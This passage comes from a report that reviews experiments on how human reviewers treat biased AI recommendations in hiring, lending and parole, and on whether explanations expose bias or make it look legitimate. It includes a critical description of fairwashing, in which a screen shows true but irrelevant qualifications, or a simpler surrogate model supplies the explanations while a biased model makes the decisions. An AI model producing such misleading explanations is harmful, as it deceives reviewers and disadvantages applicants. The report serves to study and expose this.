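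Participants who were unhappy with the finalists could name one factor that the algorithm should weigh more. They did so 286 times across both algorithms, asking for more previous experience in 101 cases and for applicants from different backgrounds in only 44. Most objections were about job qualifications, even though half the selections in the experiment excluded Turkish applicants by design.

These results fit poorly with the prediction that explanations help by exposing bias, because people who noticed the bias didn't correct the scores more than those who didn't. An explanation could therefore make many more reviewers aware of a bias and lower their fairness ratings while barely changing who gets the job.

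Some evidence suggests that prejudiced people are less likely to notice bias. Each additional point on a five-point scale of negative feelings about Turkish people roughly doubled the odds of not reporting a bias towards Germans. However, this analysis included people who had used the fair algorithm and had no bias to find, so it may partly measure how ready people are to suspect discrimination.

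### When other evidence contradicts the advice

In the American experiment, the candidates were equally good and the AI's advice served as a tie-breaker. People could follow it without choosing a weaker candidate, so it is unsurprising that many did. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people would follow an AI's advice when they had a clear reason to disagree with it.

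In one experiment, participants acted as board members of a Dutch secondary school who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a score from 1 to 10 for future performance and a short written evaluation from a human resources officer. The teacher with the lowest score always had a positive or mixed evaluation, while the teacher with the worst evaluation had a higher score. Some participants believed that the score came from an algorithm, and others believed that it came from human consultants. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

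Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that very few people dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. In their first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% did so when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 participants, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Around four in five participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The studies found no automation bias, in the sense of deferring to an algorithm more than to a human expert.

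The comparison with human advice is useful because it helps separate faith in machines from faith in experts. Wilson and colleagues had no such comparison, so we can't tell whether their participants would have copied a biased human colleague just as closely.

The second study also tested selective adherence. For some participants the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. A third study repeated the test with civil servants in February 2021. The table shows the share of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

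| Source of the score | Public, Dutch surname | Public, Moroccan surname | Civil servants, Dutch surname | Civil servants, Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Both combined | 8.6% | 12.3% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Among the public, the low score counted more heavily against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (12.3% versus 8.6%). This is the main evidence for selective adherence, but it is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant with the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = .042), but not with a two-sided test (p = .083). Nearly all of it comes from the human advice, since the gap was only one percentage point with the algorithm's score.

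The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They also followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants (4.8% versus 8.6% in the full sample of 1,345). A few weeks earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account to flag claims for checking, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them of Moroccan or Turkish origin.

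Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. About a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also accept that civil servants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially on a panel linked to the government. Without a group of civil servants from before the scandal, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

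Participants in the three studies were not told that the score was biased, and a low score for one Moroccan-Dutch teacher doesn't prove that it was. The studies show how people treat advice that happens to fit a stereotype. Research on courts provides stronger evidence, though it applies to hiring only by analogy. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a White one. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI advice in courts, race also predicts when judges depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

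The same review shows that the rate at which people follow recommendations depends heavily on how it is measured. Judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, whereas participants in a laboratory study changed their predictions after only 7% of recommendations. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a judge who would have released the defendant anyway counts as following a recommendation to release, even though the tool didn't change the decision.

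### Professionals and real recruiters

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who don't hire for a living. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues instead studied 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. The AI always explained its recommendations, so the experiment can't show how far people follow recommendations without explanations. However, comparison with a group that had no AI shows how much each version of the AI changed people's choices.

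The professionals followed both AIs' recommendations at almost the same low rate. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

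The discriminatory AI still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it became a preference for men. The discriminatory AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, even though it ignored both attributes, and it isn't clear why. German and Italian professionals each said they preferred applicants of their own nationality, so they may have been less willing to give up that preference.

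The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. The AI's bias seems to have added to their own, rather than affecting only people who already agreed with it.

A biased tool can therefore do harm even when reviewers often reject its recommendations. Suppose reviewers working alone would give 52 of every 100 jobs to women. If a tool always recommends the man and reviewers follow it 55% of the time, women get 45 jobs. The gap now favors men, even though reviewers rejected almost half of the recommendations.

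The difference between 55% and 90% cannot be attributed to professional expertise, because too much else differed. The professionals had money at stake, saw explanations, and had been thinking about discrimination before they started. The applicants also differed in quality, which gave people other grounds for choosing.

Results from working recruiters are more hopeful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 58,765 vacancies on the Danish job portal Jobindex between 2023 and 2025. It reports a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, so 1 means equal chances. This ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations and 0.79 for the candidates recruiters contacted from the AI's list. It rose to 0.85 when the people those recruiters found through their own searches were included, compared with 0.81 for recruiters who didn't use the recommendations.

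These recruiters removed part of the AI's bias. Unlike the laboratory participants, they could look beyond the AI's suggestions and search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. But they couldn't see names or photos, so they had no direct way to act on a gender stereotype or to notice that the list favoured men. They also decided when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The vacancies where they used the AI may have had fairer lists anyway.

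### How much an explanation can still change

When uptake is already 90%, an explanation can raise it by at most 10 points. Suppose an explanation persuades a third of the people who would otherwise have overridden the recommendation. Uptake would rise by about 3 points if it started at 90%, and by 15 if it started at 55%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, with one decision per person, detecting the first increase takes about 1,070 people per group and detecting the second takes about 160. If a researcher finds no significant increase at 90%, the reason may be that uptake had little room to rise.

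An explanation that exposes the bias could change people's choices far more than one that makes the bias seem legitimate. In the American experiment, returning people to their unaided choices for well-paid jobs would have lowered the White majority from 90% to 49%. An experiment with equally good candidates and severe bias is therefore much better at detecting the first effect than the second.

The same problem arises with moderate bias. Wilson and colleagues' participants already favoured each group about as often as the moderately biased AI did, so the outcome gap would hardly widen if an explanation only made people follow that AI more closely.

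Fairness ratings are further from a limit. The German-speaking participants rated the biased algorithm 3.2 out of 5 for fairness and the fair one 3.7, so an explanation could raise or lower those ratings a lot. Because of this alone, an experiment could find that giving reasons makes a biased tool seem fairer but doesn't change uptake. Such a result wouldn't show that people's opinions have no influence on their decisions.

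The Dutch experiments leave the most room for persuasion, since about nine in ten people rejected a score that contradicted the written evaluation. A plausible reason for the low score, such as "poor results in earlier classes", might have changed many of their minds. Hiring experiments on this question should therefore include pairs of candidates in which a biased AI recommends the weaker one and gives a respectable reason. Researchers should also run a pilot without reasons to check that people don't already follow nearly all the recommendations.

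## Explanations that name gender and explanations that name job-related reasons

In an experiment released in 2022 and published in final form in 2024, Schoeffer and colleagues compared how reviewers treated tools that gave the same recommendations for different reasons. Nothing else on the screen changed, so any difference in how reviewers treated the tools had to come from the reasons. The task was to work out someone's occupation from a short biography, a common step in online recruiting.

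### One set of recommendations, two sets of reasons

The researchers recruited 600 people online and randomly assigned them to three equal groups. Everyone read the same 14 biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher, earning five pence for each correct answer. One group saw only the recommendation. The other two groups also saw coloured words in the text, blue for those that pointed to a professor and orange for those that pointed to a teacher.

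The coloured words came from two models with no vocabulary in common. The job-related model could use only words typical of professors' or teachers' biographies, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The gendered model could use only words that predict whether someone is a man or a woman. These included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", as well as proxies such as "dance", "art" and "engineering". Both models added up a weight for each word, so the explanations were faithful. The researchers then chose biographies on which the two models agreed.

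The researchers also chose cases in which the AI mostly followed a gender stereotype, recommending "professor" for six of the seven men and "teacher" for six of the seven women. Half of those twelve recommendations were wrong, since three of those six men were teachers and three of those six women were professors. The AI correctly classified the remaining man as a teacher and the remaining woman as a professor.

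| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people's decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in demotion errors | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

A demotion error means calling a professor a teacher. Neither kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate (p = .26 for the difference among the three accuracy figures). Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 57%.

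Perceived fairness differed by one point between people who saw gendered words in the explanation and people who saw job-related ones. The gap in overrides was smaller: Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary for the University of Texas, that the override rate was 4.5 percentage points higher among people who saw gendered words. People who gave the AI the lowest possible fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest.

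Overrides fell from 52% to 31% over the four steps of the fairness scale, or about 5 points per step. The two explanations were one step apart in perceived fairness, which would predict about 5 points more overrides with gendered words, close to the 4.5 that the researchers found. Gendered words may therefore have led people to override the AI more often by making it seem less fair. But participants rated fairness only after making their decisions, so overriding the AI may instead have led them to rate it as less fair.

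### A narrower gap without better judgment

People who saw no explanation mistook women professors for teachers in 41.3% of decisions, and men professors in 21.9%. Explanations that pointed to gendered words halved this gap. They also narrowed the gap in the opposite error. Without explanations, people mistook 58.9% of the men teachers for professors, compared with 39.9% of the women teachers.

An invented example shows how errors could become more equal even though people were no better at spotting them. It leaves out the two biographies that went against the stereotype and assumes that people can't tell the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

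| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of "teacher" for women | 40% | 50% |
| Overrides of "professor" for men | 30% | 40% |
| Women professors called teachers | 60% | 50% |
| Men professors called teachers | 30% | 40% |
| Gap in demotion errors | 30 points | 10 points |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |

Each extra override of "teacher" for a woman corrects an error if she is a professor and creates one if she is a teacher. There are equal numbers of women professors and women teachers, so the corrected and new errors cancel out. The same happens with the men. Demotion errors now affect fewer women professors and more men professors, which narrows the gap, but the total number of errors stays the same.

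The real data follow this pattern. With gendered words, people made somewhat more corrective overrides for women (p = .083) and somewhat more detrimental ones for men (p = .078). Neither change was significant on its own, but detrimental overrides overall rose significantly (p = .012). With job-related words, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men (p = .011), and both gaps widened. Although the job-related explanations were truthful and contained nothing objectionable, they made people more inclined to accept stereotyped errors.

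Whether the narrower gap is an improvement depends on what the employer wants. Women professors are less likely to miss out on suitable vacancies, but some men professors miss out instead. The accuracy result might not apply in practice, because Schoeffer and colleagues made the stereotyped recommendations wrong half the time. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and gendered words lead reviewers to override an extra ten of every 100 recommendations without knowing which are wrong. They will correct two mistakes and undo eight good recommendations, so accuracy will fall by 6 percentage points.

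### What would people have thought without a reason?

The researchers didn't ask the group without explanations to rate the AI's fairness, because these participants knew nothing about how it reached its recommendations. The results therefore don't show whether job-related words raised perceived fairness, gendered words lowered it, or both. A rating of 3.5 from this group would have meant that job-related reasons added nothing, while a rating of 2.5 would have meant that gendered words did no damage.

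Two of the three fairness statements, about bias and about ethical standards, would have made sense without any explanation, so future experiments should include such statements for every group. The third was about whether it was fair for the AI to consider the highlighted words, so part of the one-point difference may reflect what people thought of the words themselves.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, did include a group that was given no reason. In their hiring experiment, 209 US residents read about Taylor, a woman who had just graduated and applied to a software company. The company's AI rejected her. One version of the rejection email gave no reason, another said that she lacked the necessary experience, and a third said "because you are a woman".

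On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the decision 1.91 points less fair when the reason given was her gender than when no reason was given. When the reason was a lack of experience, they rated it 0.60 points fairer than with no reason, though this difference just missed significance (p = .06, 95% CI −0.03 to 1.22). The drop in fairness from naming gender therefore made up about three quarters of the difference between the two reasons.

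A second experiment gives even weaker evidence that the company gains from offering a respectable reason. In it, 406 people read about an AI that made a woman with heart symptoms wait in an emergency room. Giving a medical reason raised perceived fairness by only 0.19 points (p = .54), while naming her gender as the reason lowered it by 1.66 points.

Lima and colleagues also asked how much blame each party deserved for Taylor's rejection.

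| Blame (0 to 6) | No reason | Lack of experience | Her gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 |
| Its developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 |
| The company | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 |

Explanations that named gender raised the blame for the people behind the AI but not for the AI itself. Lima and colleagues warn that developers could escape blame by choosing explanations that hide discrimination. The results support this worry, but they also suggest that an employer could escape just as much blame by giving no reason.

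This experiment is limited as evidence about reviewers because participants judged a single rejection and made no decisions themselves. Those who read about a lack of experience had no sign that the AI was biased, and the reason was believable for someone fresh out of college. Reviewers who repeatedly see the same tool prefer men may react differently from these observers.

### Gender as one reason among six

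The loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, published in 2024, compared a model that used gender directly with one that used a proxy for gender. It included a group that saw no explanations, and participants in that group both rated fairness and made decisions.

Each participant judged ten loan applicants, five men and five women, and then ten more. The AI predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay on time. The researchers define gender parity as the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, so equal rates would give 1. The AI alone scored 0.67. The applicants' profiles listed gender for some participants and university for others. In the university version, the AI marked down graduates of women's colleges. The explanation was a chart with one bar for gender or university and five for ordinary attributes, such as occupation and loan size.

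After the first ten applicants, the researchers told all participants that the AI had accepted 60% of the men and 40% of the women. They added that a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's, a guideline from US anti-discrimination law. Some of the participants who had seen the applicants' universities also got a chart showing which colleges had mostly female students.

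The table shows how much each measure changed. The explanation rows compare different people, while the disclosure rows compare the same people before and after disclosure. An asterisk marks changes that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What changed | Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Share of women accepted | Gender parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI uses gender** | | | |
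| Explanation added | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| **AI uses women's colleges** | | | |
| Explanation added | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| Bias and colleges disclosed, no explanation | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |
| Bias and colleges disclosed, with explanation | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

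When the chart showed gender, people rated the AI almost one point less fair, and many more gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. Yet the share of women they accepted was 13 percentage points lower than among people who saw no chart, while the share of men hardly changed.

When the chart showed a women's college, people also accepted fewer women, making their decisions more biased, but their ratings of the AI's fairness didn't change significantly. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.06 to +0.28, so any increase was probably small. This is a better test than the hiring story of whether respectable-looking reasons make a biased tool seem fairer than no reasons would, and there was little sign that they do.

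Their written comments suggest that without a chart, some participants relied on their own ideas about which colleges were good, whereas with a chart, they tended to adopt the AI's opinion that women's colleges were bad and mixed ones were good. One participant without a chart dismissed a mixed college as not very prestigious.

Explanations also raised accuracy, by 4 percentage points when the AI used gender and 2 when it used colleges. This isn't reassuring, because agreeing with the AI's bias counted as accurate. Goyal and colleagues had added gender to real loan records so that 60% of men but only 40% of women repaid on time, and their estimates of the right answers took this difference into account.

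### Why naming gender had opposite effects

In both experiments, people thought less of an AI that visibly used gender. The gap between men and women then narrowed when people judged biographies but widened when they judged loans. One experiment compared errors and the other compared acceptances, but that difference alone doesn't explain why people overrode the AI more often with biographies and moved towards its bias with loans.

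A likely reason is that the explanations differed in what they showed besides gender. The gendered model highlighted only gendered words, so participants who objected to them had no other grounds for agreeing with the AI. In the loan experiment, gender was one of six bars, so participants could disregard it and still find a reason to turn the woman down. Some did, and one explained that there were plenty of negatives apart from gender. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it.

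Participants may also have had less confidence in their own judgment about loans. Most people know roughly what professors and teachers do, but few know whether a teacher's aide in Nevada will repay $4,799 on time. One participant wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". People who trusted AI more before the experiment made less fair decisions when shown explanations than those who trusted it less, which fits this account.

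An experiment could test the first idea by showing one group "gender: male" alone and another group the same line among five qualifications. In the hiring example at the start of the report, a screen that shows both "stronger references" and "gender: male" might do more harm than one that shows either line alone, because a reviewer could disapprove of the gender line and still act on the references line.

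### Leaving gender out of the model

People who saw job-related words evidently took the absence of gendered ones as a sign of fairness. Employers encourage this natural assumption when they assure applicants that a tool ignores gender. Researchers call the idea "fairness through unawareness", and it fails because a model can infer gender from proxies.

Schoeffer and colleagues describe earlier research on the same collection of biographies, in which a model misclassified women surgeons more often than men surgeons. Such differences persisted after the researchers removed pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. The remaining words still differed between men's and women's biographies, and the model had been trained on biographies in which most surgeons were men.

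Newer studies find the same problem in application documents. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) tested letters with names and gendered words removed. Models could still guess the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy. Removing the phrases that revealed gender reduced accuracy by at most 5.5%, leaving it above chance.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports similar results for German résumés written by language models. Gender remained easy to recover even after the researchers anonymised the text and made its grammar gender-neutral. One of the most consistent clues was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker. A reviewer who saw this word highlighted would probably not link it to gender.

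Some models seem to use gender in their recommendations, although being able to recover it doesn't prove that they do. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 versions without names that differed only in details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 language models they tested could infer gender from hobbies and activities alone, and they tended to favour the versions whose details suggested a Chinese or White man.

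A model that uses gender can also be fairer than one that doesn't. Suppose a tool ranks applicants by years of unbroken employment, and equally capable women average two years fewer than men because more of them took parental leave. A model without access to gender gives these women lower scores, while one with access can learn that a woman with six years performs as well as a man with eight. Both models depend on gender, the first through the career break and the second directly, but the second produces a smaller outcome gap.

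Using the second model may be illegal, and an employer could achieve much the same by not counting parental leave as a break. But the example shows why a list of attributes is a poor guide to fairness. The fairer model's explanation would include "gender: female", while the other's would list only "years of unbroken employment". Reviewers who reacted like the participants in these experiments would prefer the less fair model.

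According to research that Schoeffer and colleagues cite, people object less to a model's use of gender or race after learning that this makes the model more accurate or its errors more equal across groups. Reviewers therefore need information about a tool's results for men and women as well as a list of its inputs.

### Reasons that make a biased tool look fair

An employer or developer can easily hide a bias by programming the screen to show a qualification on which the favored applicant is ahead. In the hiring example, the program always picks the man. When two applicants have the same total score, he must be ahead on at least one of the four qualifications unless they tie on all of them. The screen might show "stronger references" for one man and "better education" for another, and each statement about the applicants would be true.

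This works even without matching. If each score is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, the man has a 40% chance of scoring higher on any one qualification and an 87% chance of scoring higher on at least one of four. The counterfactual explanations in Kuhl and Bush's experiment misled in the same way.

Researchers call this fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a more technical version for tools that are too complicated to explain directly. Someone builds a second, simpler model whose predictions closely match the unfair model's, but which appears to rely only on acceptable attributes. The explanations come from the simpler model, while the unfair one still makes the decisions.

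*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) shows that a tool can look fair even when no one intends to deceive. Its model used a single rule to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam: Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

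The researchers had 83 people judge eight candidates each. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw how accurate the model was. A third group saw all this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other attributes, and the profiles of three similar people from the past. All the information was accurate, but none of it revealed the model's rule. The profiles of similar people showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which concealed that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

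People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the first group did. The first group rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9 out of 7, and the groups with more information gave it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the others. Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was doing.

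This supports the legitimacy prediction more strongly than the earlier experiments do, because the first group had almost no explanation and the third followed the biased model more often. But each group had only 27 or 28 people, and the task was predicting exam results. Correll and colleagues also had no unbiased model for comparison, so the extra charts may have made people more compliant in general.

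Tan and colleagues ran their tests with and without asking the language model to explain its recommendation, and report that asking may amplify the bias. An employer who adds written reasons to a tool should therefore check whether the recommendations have changed before asking how reviewers respond.

### Acting on a bias that people can see

A defender of explanations can reply that none of this justifies hiding gender when the tool uses it. Gendered words halved the gap in demotion errors, and in the loan experiment people accepted more women once they had both the chart and the disclosure.

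The loan results support this reply only in part. When the AI used women's colleges, explanations lowered gender parity by 0.10, and adding disclosure then raised it by 0.16. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had both with people who had neither. Parity differed by 0.03 for colleges and 0.01 for gender, and neither difference was significant. People with both were much more aware of the bias, but their decisions were about as fair as those of people who saw only the predictions. Disclosure seems mainly to have offset the loss of parity caused by the charts.

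The effect of disclosure is also uncertain, since everyone received at least some disclosure before judging the second ten applicants. People may have changed their decisions partly because they had grown used to the charts. They had also just read about discrimination and the 80% guideline, which made it obvious what the researchers hoped to see. A group that judged 20 applicants without any disclosure would have helped separate these influences.

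The 2026 parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, seems at first to offer the best support for the reply. For each of the 48 participants, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and White candidates, ignoring its direction. This gap averaged 26.6 points when people decided alone, 16.7 when they had an AI's recommendations, and 11.1 when they also saw a chart of the AI's supposed bias. The gap between men and women shrank similarly.

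But each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance tends to produce larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who is right 60% of the time, whatever the candidate's race, will show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation in advance and concluded that the unequal numbers weren't a problem. This calculation suggests otherwise, since it reproduces nearly all of the improvement without any change in how people treat the two groups. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that seeing a bias helps people correct it.

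How reviewers can respond to a bias they notice depends on what other information they have. In the hiring example, they have the score sheet, so a reviewer who reads "gender: male" can ignore the recommendation and compare the scores. The reviewer loses nothing by this, because the program never used the scores. The biographies were harder to judge without help, so people who distrusted the AI could only override it more often and hope they were right.

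Reviewers also need to recognise the bias in each case. Some participants in the loan experiment couldn't remember which colleges were for women, even after the disclosure about them. One participant who hadn't received the list suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was discriminatory. A label next to the college's name would have prevented this difficulty, and a future experiment could easily test it.

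Employers who know enough about a tool's bias to show it to reviewers should usually fix the tool instead. Goyal and colleagues accept this but point out that it isn't always possible, for example when a company rents access to a model it can't change. Such a company could still tell its reviewers how the tool's recommendations differ between equally qualified men and women, and have them assess the applicants before seeing its recommendations.

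## Experiments that vary both the gender bias and the explanation

The biography and loan experiments varied what the explanation showed, but the AI's gender bias was always in the same direction. Two experiments from 2025 varied the bias as well. Kuhl and Bush compared an AI that favoured men with one that favoured women. *It's only fair when I think it's fair* (Zipperling, Deck and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that treated men and women differently with one that accepted them at the same rate.

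### Sixty hiring decisions

In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, people recruited online played a hiring manager at a large company. They chose between two candidates 60 times, each time looking at two headshots and the four scores described at the start of the report. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with an AI's recommendations, and the last 20 alone. There were four groups, one for each combination of bias (towards men or women) and explanation (none or a counterfactual).

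A typical explanation read, "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." When the two candidates were a man and a woman, the reason given was never the real one.

After exclusions, 294 people remained. Average uptake in the four groups ranged from 63% to 75%. Neither the explanations (p = .123) nor the gender the AI favoured (p = .882) made a significant difference. About half the participants had an AI that favoured men and half had one that favoured women, so their own gender preferences should roughly cancel out, and average uptake would have been near 50% if everyone had ignored the AI. It was 70% when the candidates were comparable, so the biased advice did influence participants' choices.

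The result for explanations is much less clear. The test's reported 202 degrees of freedom imply that it included 206 people, not 294. This is probably because it covered only pairs in which the man and woman had the same total score, and not everyone saw such a pair. The score differences had a standard deviation of 5 points, so about 8% of pairs should tie. With 14 mixed pairs per phase, about 202 of the 294 people would then see at least one tie while using the AI, which is close to 206.

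If that is right, most people contributed only one or two choices to the uptake result. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, uptake differed by about 8 points between the explained and unexplained groups, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about 11 points. The explanations might have had no effect on uptake, or might have changed it by almost 20 points.

The lack of a significant effect on trust (p = .382) is a firmer result, because everyone filled in the questionnaire. After each phase, participants also rated their confidence in their own decisions. Confidence changed over the session only among people whose AI favoured men, and explanations had no significant effect on confidence.

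### What people noticed

Only eight of the 294 participants mentioned any systematic bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the AI. The biased AI picked the same gender in all 14 mixed-gender pairs, which an AI choosing at random would do about once in 8,000 sessions.

People were paying at least some attention. Fifty-one of them tried to work out the AI's rule, suggesting for example that it gave extra weight to education or soft skills, or that it preferred the candidate on the left. Another 77 called it good, bad, confusing or illogical. Some of them may have sensed that something was wrong without connecting it to gender.

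Eight is probably an undercount, though. The question was optional and open-ended, and about a third of participants reported nothing. Some may have noticed the pattern but not thought it worth mentioning. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked directly about bias towards German applicants and got many more positive answers, although some of those were guesses.

Eight people are too few to show whether explanations helped anyone notice the bias. Even a six-to-two split between people who saw explanations and people who didn't could easily be due to chance. Besides, the explanations pointed to education or references, so there is no obvious reason they would have drawn attention to gender.

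### What happened after the AI was gone

The most surprising result came from the last 20 choices. Kuhl and Bush wanted to know whether people adopt an AI's bias and keep it when they decide alone. They were building on *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 study by the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, which had found that this can happen after people work with a biased AI.

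They subtracted how often each person chose the man before using the AI from how often that person chose him afterwards, so a positive result means a shift towards men. They used only pairs with equal total scores, because someone who picks a better-qualified man isn't necessarily biased. This left 130 people who had seen such a pair both before and after using the AI.

Without explanations, people became more likely to choose candidates of the gender their AI had favoured. With counterfactual explanations, people became more likely to choose candidates of the other gender. The effect of the AI's bias differed significantly with and without explanations (interaction p = .003).

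If this is right, an explanation can matter even when it doesn't visibly change how often people follow the tool. A recruiter might follow a tool's biased recommendations in the morning, then lean toward the other gender in the afternoon when filling a post without it. The employer would not see this in records of how often people follow the tool.

### How solid the reversal is

The interaction would just remain significant after a strict correction for all 16 tests the paper reports across uptake, later choices, confidence and trust, which counts in its favour. But Kuhl and Bush hadn't predicted it. They had predicted that people in general would move towards the AI's bias, and the test of that prediction was not significant (p = .378).

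The interaction also doesn't show that each of the four groups really moved. It combines two claims, that people copy the bias without explanations and that they reverse it with them. The reported statistics make it possible to estimate how strong the evidence is for each claim separately, if the groups are treated as equal in size. It turns out that only one of the two can be significant, and the statistics fit either of these possibilities:

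| Difference between people who had used the male-favouring and female-favouring AI | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | About 42 points towards the AI's bias (p ≈ .006) | About 23 points towards it (p ≈ .13) |
| Counterfactual explanation | About 23 points away from the AI's bias (p ≈ .13) | About 42 points away from it (p ≈ .006) |

Under possibility A, the evidence is good that people copied the bias when they saw no explanations, but explanations may only have stopped the copying, not caused a reversal. Under B, the evidence for a reversal is good, but the evidence that anyone copied the bias is weak. Either way, the experiment supports the claim that explanations changed the lasting effect of the bias better than it supports the claim that people copied the bias without explanations and reversed it with them.

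These seemingly large effects come from very few choices. By the same calculation as before, the 130 people averaged about 1.6 equal-score pairs in each phase, before and after using the AI. More than half of them would have had just one in a given phase, and a person with one choice before and one after can only move by 100 points or not at all. The average group moved by roughly 16 points, or about eight choices out of 50.

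The restriction to equal scores was meant to make the comparison fair, but it excluded about 95% of the data. The 294 participants made 8,232 unaided choices between a man and a woman, and the analysis used around 420. A regression that included all of these choices and adjusted for the difference between the candidates' scores would be a much stronger test. Kuhl and Bush have published their data, so anyone can run this analysis.

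The paper also reports inconsistent group sizes. The text gives 31 people in each of the four groups (124 in total), while a table gives 37 for the group that had the male-favouring AI with explanations (130 in total). The degrees of freedom fit 130, so the table is probably right. That group also lost the fewest people in the uneven exclusions described earlier, so it may not be fully comparable with the others.

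The lack of an unbiased AI matters less here than it does for uptake. If everyone drifted 10 points towards women during the session, perhaps because they guessed what the researchers were interested in, subtracting the female-favouring groups from the male-favouring ones would remove the drift. But the drift would still distort the result for any single group. People who had used the male-favouring AI and moved 5 points towards women would seem to have reversed its bias, when in fact it had moved them 5 points towards men. Separating the AI's effect from the drift would require a group that used an unbiased AI, or none at all.

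### Why explanations might cause a reversal

Kuhl and Bush suggest psychological reactance, the tendency to push back when one feels pressured, as the cause. On this account, the explanations made participants vaguely aware of the AI's preferences, and participants overcompensated once they were free to choose. Kuhl and Bush proposed this only after seeing the results, and they didn't ask participants whether they had felt pressured or irritated.

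Some of the other results fit poorly with reactance. People who resent an AI's advice should trust it less and override it more while using it, but neither trust nor uptake differed significantly. It's also unclear how people could react against a preference for men without noticing it. They could have reacted to it unconsciously, but the experiment's only evidence of that is the reversal that reactance is supposed to explain.

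Another possible reason is the wording of the explanations, each of which was about the candidate who had lost. Someone using the male-favouring AI read 14 times that a woman would have been recommended if one of her scores had been higher. This may have made participants sympathise with the women, or see them as near misses who deserved another chance. This is also a guess, but it would be easy to test by telling one group why the winner won ("candidate A has stronger education") and another why the loser lost. If only the second group moves against the AI's bias, sympathy is a better explanation than resistance.

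Another group should see a faithful explanation: "If candidate B had been a man, I would have recommended candidate B." This would probably lead far more people to notice the bias, and they might then deliberately correct for it.

### Whether the effect lasts

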